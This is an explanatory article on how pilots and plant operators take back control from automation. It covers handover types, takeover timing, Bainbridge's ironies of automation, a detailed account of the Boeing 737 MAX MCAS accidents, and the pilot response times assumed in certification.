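# Taking back control from automation: the knowledge and time pilots and other operators need

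## What does taking back control from automation involve?

Automation in aircraft, cars and industrial plants does work that people once did by hand, such as holding an altitude, staying in a lane or regulating a chemical process. A person still supervises most of these systems and takes back control when the automation fails or meets conditions it cannot handle. A handover is the transfer of control from the system to the person, whether or not the system announces it. The person's part in this, from noticing the problem to steadying the machine, is called a takeover.

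Regulators have approved many automated systems on the assumption that a person will be able to take back control. Whether the person can do so depends on what they know, what the system shows them, how much time they have and how recently they have practised. Much of the evidence comes from aviation. The cognitive scientist Norman (1989) took his case studies in *The "Problem" of Automation* from flying because he considered it the best documented industrial setting.

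### Autopilots, autothrottles and the two pilots

*Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how an autopilot steers. The pilot selects a target, such as a heading of 270 degrees. The autopilot compares it with the current heading, calculates how far to bank, and drives electric motors called servos that move the control surfaces. An autopilot has several modes, and it behaves differently in each. In heading mode, for instance, it holds the selected heading indefinitely, regardless of the route the pilot has programmed. Most autopilots in light aircraft do not control engine power, so if the pilot selects a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the autopilot keeps raising the nose until the wing stalls and loses lift.

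An autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, controls engine power. It makes the small, repetitive adjustments needed whenever the nose goes up or down (Jetwhine, *Autothrottles*, 2025), and it usually works with the autopilot.

A stability augmentation system damps disturbances while the pilot flies the aircraft. For helicopters, the FAA's *Rotorcraft Loss of Control Prevention/Recovery Systems* (2026) classes it as "hands on", whereas a full autopilot allows "hands off" flight with the pilot monitoring. When stability augmentation fails, the pilot keeps flying as before, but the aircraft is less steady. US certification rules, as given by the FAA (2022), therefore require a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. The pilot must also be able to counter the failure at first without exceptional skill or strength.

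An airliner's two pilots have different jobs. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, and under the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) that pilot counts as flying even while the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. This role was previously called "pilot not flying", but in 2003 the FAA began to stress the newer name, reasoning that a title should describe what someone is doing.

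### Four kinds of handover

In a planned handover, the pilot chooses when to take control. Autopilots are approved for use only above a stated minimum height, so a pilot who intends to land by hand switches the autopilot off before descending to that height. By then the pilot knows the speed, height and wind, and has both hands in position.

Other handovers begin with an alert. Some autopilots disconnect by themselves in turbulence when they reach a limit on trim or control movement. (Trim is the adjustment that holds the nose at a given angle without constant force from the pilot.) The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016) requires a visual warning and an aural warning unlike any other cockpit sound after any disconnection, because a pilot has to take manual control immediately. The pilot then knows that the autopilot has disconnected but may not know why.

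A silent failure triggers no alert. The FAA (2022) describes an airliner that lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before the pilots recovered it and landed with nobody hurt. Investigators found that an autopilot fault could roll such an aircraft so slowly that the crew would barely feel it. Without a view of the horizon, the crew could have caught the roll only by watching the instruments closely and continuously.

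In an override, the operator takes control while the automation is still engaged and giving commands. For example, a pilot who gets an urgent instruction from the collision-avoidance system may pull hard on the controls without first switching off the autopilot. According to the FAA, about 25 pounds of force is enough to disconnect the autopilot on some aircraft types. Applying less force can be worse than applying none, because an autopilot with altitude hold engaged responds to steady pressure on the controls by trimming the aircraft the other way. The FAA warns that in several cases, pilots who tried to "help" their autopilot lost control and crashed. The crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents also had to counter automatic trim that kept operating.

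### Six steps and one clock

A takeover has six steps. The pilot detects a sign, such as a falling number or a control wheel at an odd angle, and recognises it as trouble rather than a gust or a normal correction. The pilot then diagnoses the failure well enough to choose the right action, decides what to do, acts, and stabilises the aircraft. The order can vary, since a pilot may level the wings first and look for the cause afterwards. But as the FAA points out in its guidance on monitoring, pilots cannot intervene until they have correctly recognised a condition that calls for it, and they must then know which intervention fits.

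These steps have to fit into the time available, which runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm:

detect + recognise + diagnose + decide + act + stabilise ≤ time available

Researchers often measure only part of this sum. Response time here means recognition time (from the first sign to knowing that something is wrong) plus reaction time (from then to the first corrective action), without the time spent stabilising.

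In an invented case, an airliner is on approach at 140 knots when the autothrottle stops holding the speed, with no alert and the engines at idle. The speed falls by one knot per second. At 110 knots the wing stalls, too close to the ground to recover, so the time available is 30 seconds. Stabilising takes eight seconds, because the engines need time to build up thrust and the pilot has to steady the nose as they do. In this example, the speed keeps falling at the same rate until the pilot has finished stabilising.

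| Step | Pilot who has been working the throttles | Pilot who has been watching |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 s | 12 s |
| Recognise | 2 s | 5 s |
| Diagnose | 2 s | 6 s |
| Decide | 1 s | 2 s |
| Act | 1 s | 1 s |
| Stabilise | 8 s | 8 s |
| Total | 18 s | 34 s |

The first pilot finishes with 12 seconds to spare. The second pushes the thrust levers forward after 26 seconds, while still flying at 114 knots, but loses the aircraft anyway. With eight seconds set aside for stabilising, the first corrective action had to come by second 22, so response times should be compared with that limit. Both pilots know what to do and can do it equally fast. The second acts later almost entirely because detecting, recognising and diagnosing the problem takes longer.

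A real crash involved some of the same problems. Mark, in *An extra set of hands*, says that US accident investigators blamed the loss of an Asiana airliner partly on a pilot unintentionally deactivating the autothrottle. They also cited the crew's failure to monitor airspeed adequately and their late decision to abandon the landing.

Recognising a failure can take far longer than in the invented case, even when a person is what fails. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which the captain subtly pretended to be incapacitated while flying an approach. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice and correct the situation, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The study also found that first officers were very reluctant to take control from a captain, and this reluctance accounted for some of the delay.

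### What the watching person lacks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why a person who has been watching a system is slower than one who has been controlling it. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and so automate as much of the job as they can. Operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, including emergencies. She argues that to handle emergencies, operators need three things that automation tends to take away.

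Taking back control requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills decay without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. He has to wait to see what each action does, and if the result looks wrong, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his own input. Something is probably wrong with the process, which is why he took over, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has neither. Bainbridge based this account on studies of manual plant control, not on tests of people who had spent years watching automation, and the evidence on pilots' skills is more mixed than her account suggests.

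The operator also needs long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, to invent a response when no procedure fits. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge thought this knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. People forget most classroom theory if it is taught without practical exercises. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to acquire.

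Operators also need a running picture of what the process is doing, which Bainbridge called working storage. It contains conclusions rather than raw readings, such as what they expect to happen next, what they have already decided, and what they will need to do in ten minutes. This picture takes time to build. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Airlines have a modest equivalent in the briefing that the FAA wants for any pilot returning from a break. An operator who must take over from automation at once has had no such preparation and can act only on minimal information.

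Engineers and psychologists describe someone in this condition as "out of the loop". Norman traces the phrase to control theory, where a loop consists of a desired state, a means of moving the system towards it, and feedback that compares the system's actual state with the desired one. A person who steers by hand is part of that loop, while one who supervises an autopilot is outside it and may lack a current picture of the system. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, write that such a person takes longer to detect a failure, or misses it, and has trouble deciding whether and how to intervene.

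Norman disagreed with those who blamed automation itself. He imagined a captain who hands the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain is no more in control than with the autopilot flying. But if an engine slowly loses power, the first officer will probably mention that the aircraft needs more and more correction, and the captain will start to wonder why. An autopilot of the time just kept correcting. On a China Airlines 747 in 1985, the autopilot held the aircraft straight against a failing outer engine until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

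In another of Norman's cases, the autopilot was quietly compensating for a large fuel leak. The control wheel had visibly turned to one side, but neither the captain nor the first officer noticed until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. Norman blamed the lack of feedback. His three incidents and thought experiment can't establish how much of the problem better feedback would remove, but they do show that a person can give up control and still know what is happening if someone or something keeps them informed. Bainbridge had earlier described the same danger in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

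### Watching for something that almost never happens

Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments going back to the 1940s and 1950s that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on an automatic alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions one by one as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

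Later experiments support the general point but suggest that the half-hour figure is too simple. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change it made. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. People responded more slowly the longer they had waited since the last change, and were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest waits than after the shortest. Their accuracy stayed at about 90 percent. They did not get slower as the session went on, although they blinked more and for longer, and a break halfway through may have refreshed them. The waits in this experiment were far shorter than in real supervision, where a pilot may go years before a particular failure occurs.

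How well people monitor automation also depends on what else they have to do. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which non-pilots looked for system faults in a flight simulation. They caught over 70 percent when they checked by hand, but substantially fewer when automation did the checking and they had two other tasks. The drop disappeared when watching the automation was their only task, which suggests that people had moved their attention to where it seemed more useful. That is sensible when the machine is reliable, but it can end badly. The crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 were absorbed by a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. It crashed in clear weather. The FAA notes that pilots are often unaware that their monitoring has got worse.

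Reliability also makes the training problem harder. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice at thinking about the process and controlling it, but operators of a system that rarely needs them get almost none. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators can supply some of the missing practice, but they can't reproduce faults that no one has anticipated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Procedures can't cover unanticipated faults either, and she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

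### Three speeds of failure

Bainbridge did not rule out people taking over. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, but an aircraft cannot shut down in flight. For processes that a person or machine must keep stable, her remedy depends on how fast the failure develops.

If a failure runs its course within a few seconds and without warning, even an operator who knows the exact state of the process cannot help. The response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge wrote, they should not build the process at all. Her example was a pressurised water reactor rather than an aircraft.

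At the other extreme, some failures leave the operator several minutes. If the process can run without intervention for that long, the operator has time for all six steps, including working out what is happening before acting.

In between, an operator may be able to "buy time" with overlearned manual responses, actions practised so often that they need almost no thought. The operator skips most of the diagnosis because instructors and engineers have done it in advance for a whole category of failures. For this to work, Bainbridge wrote, operators must practise frequently on a realistic simulator, and designers must understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that every category has a response. If the response takes more separate actions than a person can perform in time, the system must do some of them.

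Airline pilots call such responses memory items, emergency steps they carry out from memory before opening a checklist. The FAA advises airlines to avoid them where possible, to keep any list below three items, and to leave out steps that depend on a further decision. Those limits show how little an overlearned response can contain. The response also works only if the pilot recognises which category the failure belongs to. When the signs fit no practised category, or seem to fit several, the pilot has to diagnose the failure without enough time to do it.

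## What stopped two Boeing 737 MAX crews from overriding the automatic trim?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor set off an automatic function that kept trimming the aircraft nose-down. The pilots had two switches that would stop it. The Lion Air crew never used them. The Ethiopian crew used them within 40 seconds but then could not wind the trim back by hand.

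### How MCAS worked

A 737 pilot raises or lowers the nose with the control column, which tilts the elevators, two hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing that also tilts. Its position determines where the nose settles when nobody is pushing or pulling the column. An electric motor moves the stabiliser when a pilot presses thumb switches on the control wheel. The stabiliser's scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 units of one degree each.

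The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, could also command that motor. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s and had redesigned housings, tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added automatic nose-down trim by extending an existing function called speed trim. It first intended MCAS for medium speeds and later extended it to lower ones. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, gives this history in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

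A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the air, and the wing stalls if that angle gets too large. The 737 MAX measures the angle with a vane on each side of the fuselage. Each of the two flight control computers read the vane on its own side, and only one computer at a time could command the trim. The computers alternated from flight to flight, according to the Ethiopian investigators' final report on the second accident, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). MCAS therefore depended on a single vane on any given flight.

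If that vane's reading passed a threshold while the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 units per second for up to about 10 seconds. In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would fall as the nose dropped, and MCAS would then return the stabiliser to roughly its starting position. A broken vane kept giving a high reading, so MCAS did not move the stabiliser back.

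A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS with the thumb switches. Boeing assumed that a pilot who did so would keep trimming until the aircraft was fully back in balance, so the software reset after the pilot's input. If the vane's reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. If the pilot had corrected only part of the first movement, the second added to what remained.

Pulling back on the control column of a 737 normally cuts off any nose-down trim command, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing disabled the cutoff while MCAS was active because MCAS had to trim nose-down as the plane approached a stall, when pilots are often pulling back.

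The crews' remaining option was the two cutout switches just behind the flap lever. Moving either one to "cutout" removes power from the trim motor, which stops MCAS but also disables the thumb switches. The pilots then have only the trim wheels beside their seats, which move the stabiliser through cables. Each unit of trim takes about 15 turns of the wheel.

### The crew that landed

On the day before the first accident, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. Engineers had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, and the misaligned replacement read about 20 degrees too high. As the aircraft lifted off, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and kept it going for the whole flight. The captain's instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's.

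Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew reversed this with the thumb switches each time it happened, until they noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim, then restored it. The problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser (trim that keeps moving without a command), and flew on using the manual trim wheel.

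Nobody had told these pilots about MCAS. They recognised unwanted trim as a fault they already had a procedure for, and they tested that diagnosis by switching the power back on. They also had the advantages of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and of knowing that the sensor had been replaced. FlightGlobal quotes the Indonesian investigators as saying that knowing about the replacement "may have helped".

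The investigators called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta "highly unusual", because the stick shaker was still going. After landing, he told an engineer that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the control-feel system had come on. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the automatic trim or the cutout switches, and the next crew took over the aircraft without knowing what had happened.

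### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with the same 20-degree error. The stick shaker started at take-off. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, so the crew were evidently trying to work out which instruments to trust. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed back, and about five seconds after they finished, MCAS acted again. They corrected that too, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes.

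Extending the flaps had also stopped MCAS, which could not operate with them out, but the crew had no way of knowing this and retracted them again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered nearly all of these inputs. Shortly before the crash, the captain handed the controls to the first officer, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off.

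The pilots in this accident never made the diagnosis that would have led them to the cutout switches. They were strong and skilled enough to override MCAS repeatedly, but each correction countered only its effect on the trim and did not remove the cause. They had several minutes in which to use the switches, so lack of time does not explain the accident well.

### What Boeing left out of the manuals

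Neither Lion Air crew could have looked up MCAS, because Boeing had omitted any explanation of it from the pilots' manual and the conversion course. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, links the omission to Boeing's commercial goal of limiting the training required for pilots moving from the previous 737. Boeing wanted the FAA to require no more than "Level B" training, which pilots could complete on a computer without a simulator. Airlines would save the cost of simulator sessions and of taking pilots off the schedule to attend them. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

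Drawing attention to MCAS as a new flight-control function might have put Level B training at risk. Boeing staff planned to play it down by describing it as part of speed trim, and the company rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the manual, and the FAA agreed. That month, according to the NTSB, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed.

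Boeing's argument for leaving MCAS out was that if it went wrong, pilots would see the trim wheel turning or feel the column getting heavier, recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they already knew. The crew flying from Denpasar did roughly that. But the old procedure did not mention that MCAS would pause after each correction and start again five seconds later, or that it would stop if pilots extended the flaps. Both facts would have been useful to the crew of flight 610. Euronews (2019) reported that the Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

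The Ethiopian captain received little training when he converted to the MAX. In July 2018 he took a computer-based course on the differences between the MAX and its predecessor. EAIB also lists two checks in a MAX simulator, on 30 September and 1 October, about four weeks before the Lion Air accident. Simulator time alone would not have helped him much, because an instructor who had never heard of MCAS could hardly have trained him for its failure.

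### The November 2018 directive

On 7 November 2018, nine days after Lion Air 610 crashed, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, an order that operators of an aircraft type must follow. The directive revised the MAX flight manual to warn pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and increasingly heavy controls. If that happened, they were to carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure, set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

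The FAA did not name MCAS in the directive or explain that it worked only with the flaps up. In a note, it said that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting power to it. The FAA did not require this step or warn that the trim wheel might be very hard to turn afterwards.

Ethiopian Airlines recorded its compliance the next day. The French investigation bureau BEA, which took part in the Ethiopian inquiry, later criticised how the airline passed on the new information. The airline used only an electronic document system called Logipad, which gave it no way to ensure that pilots had read and understood the information.

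### Ethiopian 302

The captain of flight 302 was 29 and had flown 8,122 hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had flown 361 hours in total. They took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 at 05:38 UTC. About 10 seconds after the first officer called for the captain to raise the nose, the left angle-of-attack reading became inaccurate. It soon reached 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude readings drifted below the first officer's.

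BEA and the sensor's manufacturer concluded that something, probably a bird, had broken the vane off. EAIB disagreed. Its investigators found no bird remains by the runway and suspected the aircraft's electrical systems, which had already had problems.

The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot without success and asked, "What's going on?" It engaged on the third attempt. The false reading had also corrupted the minimum safe speed that the autopilot used, so the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed the aircraft did not need. The autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds, with the aircraft descending at about 1,400 feet per minute. Four seconds later the flaps were fully up, which met the last condition for MCAS to activate.

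| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose-down again | below 2.3 |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds, interrupting MCAS | back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew move the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands more trim, with no effect | 2.3 |
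| 05:41:21 | Speed passes the 340-knot limit and a warning sounds | |
| 05:41:47 | Captain asks about the trim; first officer tries the wheel | |
| 05:43:11 | Crew have restored power; two brief nose-up inputs follow | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | |

The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the crew moved them 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. The switches worked, but the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, half the 4.6 units it was at before MCAS started, because the captain's nine-second input had undone the second activation but almost none of the first.

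According to EAIB's figures, the second MCAS activation moved the trim 1.9 units in about seven seconds, and the captain needed nine seconds to reverse it. At that rate, he would have had to hold the thumb switch for roughly another 11 seconds to return the trim to 4.6 units. He would then have had five seconds to cut power to the trim motor before MCAS acted again.

The pilots had to hold the nose up for two and a half minutes by pulling back on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did.

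### Why the trim wheel was so hard to turn

Moving the trim from 2.3 units back to 4.6 by hand would have taken about 35 turns of the trim wheel. The captain told the first officer to try. The first officer extended the wheel's handle and, about five seconds later, reported that it was not working.

The trim wheel has to move the stabiliser against the force of the air. The pilots were adding to that force by pulling back on the control column to stop the nose from dropping. This raised the elevators, which pushed the stabiliser the opposite way from where the first officer needed to move it. Relaxing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped.

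These forces grow with the square of speed. The aircraft accelerated from 267 to 367 knots between the first activation of MCAS and the end of the cutout period, which multiplies the load by about 1.9 for the same stabiliser and elevator angles.

The plane was flying so fast because the engines were still at take-off thrust. The autothrottle should have switched modes during the climb, but the disagreement between the left and right speed data prevented this. The only sign was a small display that still read "ARM" when it should have read "N1". EAIB notes that the pilots got no explicit alert about this. They got a loud overspeed warning, which continued to the end of the flight. Both pilots mentioned the speed, but neither reduced thrust.

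At 05:43:04 the captain said they were not getting enough pitch, and a few seconds later, "Put them up." The cockpit recorder picked up a click like the cutout switches returning to normal. The FAA had told pilots not to do this, but powered trim was now the only quick way to move the stabiliser. The pilots tried again to engage the autopilot, without success, and about 32 seconds before impact they pressed the thumb switches twice, very briefly. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed the nose down for the last time. Their combined pull on the control columns weakened from 100 to 78 pounds over three and a half seconds, and the nose went from slightly above the horizon to nearly eight degrees below it. They then pulled harder than before but could not raise it again.

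Nobody knows why those last two inputs were so short. A longer input would have stopped MCAS from acting and could have begun to reduce the load on the control column.

### The dispute over the crews

EAIB attributed the Ethiopian accident to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, as summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but thought EAIB had said too little about the crew. The NTSB argued that pilots who followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft.

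Most of BEA's detailed case concerns the 76 seconds between the sensor failure and the first MCAS activation. A stick shaker calls for the stall recovery procedure, which begins with disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle. The checklist for disagreeing airspeeds begins the same way, then requires pilots to set a specified pitch and thrust. The captain lowered the nose but left the autothrottle on and kept trying to engage the autopilot. Neither pilot mentioned the airspeed disagreement message, and BEA thought they probably never saw it. The pilots barely discussed what was wrong, and the inexperienced first officer seemed overwhelmed.

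BEA also criticised the captain's two-second trim input after the first activation. Pilots who flew the scenario in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming while the column was heavy. That comparison is a little unfair to him, since they were taking part in an investigation and were prepared for the fault.

According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, both agencies also suggested that Ethiopian Airlines had failed to ensure its pilots were properly trained in the advice Boeing issued after the first accident. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, told the outlet that focusing on Boeing meant missing other safety lessons.

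Much of the evidence for the opposing view had come from the NTSB itself, three years earlier. It reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses by making a simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but had not simulated the failed sensor. Those pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no conflicting speed or altitude readings. The stabiliser movement pointed to the right procedure, and they had none of the other symptoms that, in the accidents, pointed to different problems. Research on multiple alerts suggests that the mixture the accident crews faced delays pilots' responses and narrows their attention.

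The trim also behaved differently from the failure that pilots had learned to recognise. Boeing expected them to identify a runaway from continuous nose-down trim, but MCAS ran for up to 10 seconds, stopped, and started again after pilots corrected the trim. A trim wheel turning by itself does not necessarily indicate a fault either, because the speed trim system turns it in normal manual flight.

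The flight from Denpasar is the best evidence for those who stress the existing procedure. Its crew had the same misleading alerts as the crew of flight 610 and knew nothing of MCAS, but still chose the right switches. However, they did so only after MCAS had activated several times, and they had some extra information and an extra pilot. Two crews met this fault before Boeing or the FAA had warned anyone about it, and one of them identified it. This shows that a crew could identify the fault, but Boeing's safety assessment relied on crews in general doing so promptly.

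The pilots of Flight 610 trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times, but they had trouble recognising what they were trimming against. BEA thought the Ethiopian captain should have done more of this trimming, so it is hard to explain Flight 610 by poor handling, at least until its last moments.

BEA's criticisms fit flight 302 much better. More trim before the cutout, or less thrust after it, would have made both the column and the wheel easier to move, and the pilots could have pulled the thrust levers back at any point during more than two minutes of overspeed warning. Yet this crew had also done what the FAA's directive most emphasised. They identified the problem and cut power to the trim motor in 38 seconds, but then could not move the stabiliser. A pilot who understood MCAS would have known to trim fully first and then cut the power within five seconds. The directive mentioned trimming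 first as an option.

Any account of the Ethiopian accident should therefore include the crew's omissions, but they do little to justify the original design. In 2019 the NTSB pointed out that experts generally want aircraft systems to limit the consequences of human error. MCAS made those consequences worse, because each incomplete correction left the pilots with more to correct the next time.

### The redesign

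Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. The sensors differed by 20 or 59 degrees on the three flights, so MCAS would not have started on any of them. Boeing says MCAS will also activate only once in response to a false reading, and can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. A crew that fails to diagnose the fault, or trims too little, should still be able to hold the nose up.

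In January 2020 Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training and recommended it for all MAX pilots. The FAA required the training when it allowed the aircraft to fly again that November. Pilots now practise dealing with a runaway stabiliser, turning the trim wheel by hand and flying a take-off with a false angle-of-attack reading.

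## How much time do certification rules assume pilots need?

Before the FAA approves a new airliner, the manufacturer has to show what each serious failure would do to the aircraft and how often it could happen. The effect often depends on how quickly a pilot responds. For some failures, including unwanted trim, manufacturers have assumed a response within four seconds.

### How engineers grade a failure

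The manufacturer's engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways each function could fail, such as trim that moves without a command, and grade how severely each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The more severe the effect, the rarer the failure has to be, according to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, a 1988 advisory circular that Boeing drew on for the 737 MAX.

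The usual scale has four grades:

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Failures allowed per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be too overloaded to do their tasks reliably; a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
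| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |

No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

Suppose that an angle-of-attack vane gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented rate), and that the false reading makes the aircraft trim itself nose-down. If the engineers grade the unwanted trim as major, one vane meets the limit. If they grade it as hazardous, one vane fails 100 times as often as the limit allows. They could then use two vanes and let the system trim only when both readings are high. If the vanes fail independently, the chance that both give a false high reading in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. That would meet even the catastrophic limit. However, real vanes are not fully independent, because ice or a maintenance error could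 affect both.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but the original MCAS software used only one at a time. Boeing had graded unwanted MCAS trim in normal flight as a major hazard, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. According to the NTSB, Boeing revised MCAS for low speeds in 2016, had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator, and kept the same grade.

Boeing graded one MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability could not exceed 1 in 10 million per flight hour. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, Boeing met that limit by assuming a probability of only 1 in 1,000 that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The reviewers called this approach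 non-standard and thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run.

### How a quick pilot lowers the grade

Unwanted trim can crash an aircraft if the pilot doesn't stop it, but may do little harm if the pilot stops it within a few seconds. Engineers therefore have to assume how the pilot will respond before they can grade the severity of the failure. If they assume a quick and correct response, the severity grade is lower and the design needs less redundancy. If real pilots respond more slowly, the aircraft has too little protection against that failure.

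FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond appropriately. One condition was that manufacturers designed controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing told the NTSB that it assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted control input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure. It also assumed they would immediately trim away any heavy control force and follow memorised procedures to deal with the fault. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

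The FAA's flight test guide took the same view of heavy controls. It said such forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration" because pilots would act at once to relieve them. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had to resist heavy control forces for two and a half minutes.

Boeing had evidence that a slow response to unwanted MCAS trim could make the fault catastrophic, rather than major as it was with a prompt response. In a simulator test described by the House Transportation Committee, a response that took more than 10 seconds led to a result judged catastrophic.

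A rough calculation shows how much Boeing was asking of pilots. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and a slow response makes it catastrophic, at most 1 crew in 10,000 can respond slowly without pushing the overall risk above 1 in 1 billion per flight hour. Engineers did not have to make this calculation, and they would have struggled to estimate how often crews would be slow. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

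### One second to recognise, three to react

The four-second figure comes from FAA guidance for flight tests. When engineers trigger an autopilot malfunction in a test, for example, the pilot knows what is coming and how to correct it. An immediate correction would show little about an ordinary flight, so the pilot has to wait. The guidance allows at least one second for recognising the failure. The pilot then waits another one to three seconds, depending on the phase of flight, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023).

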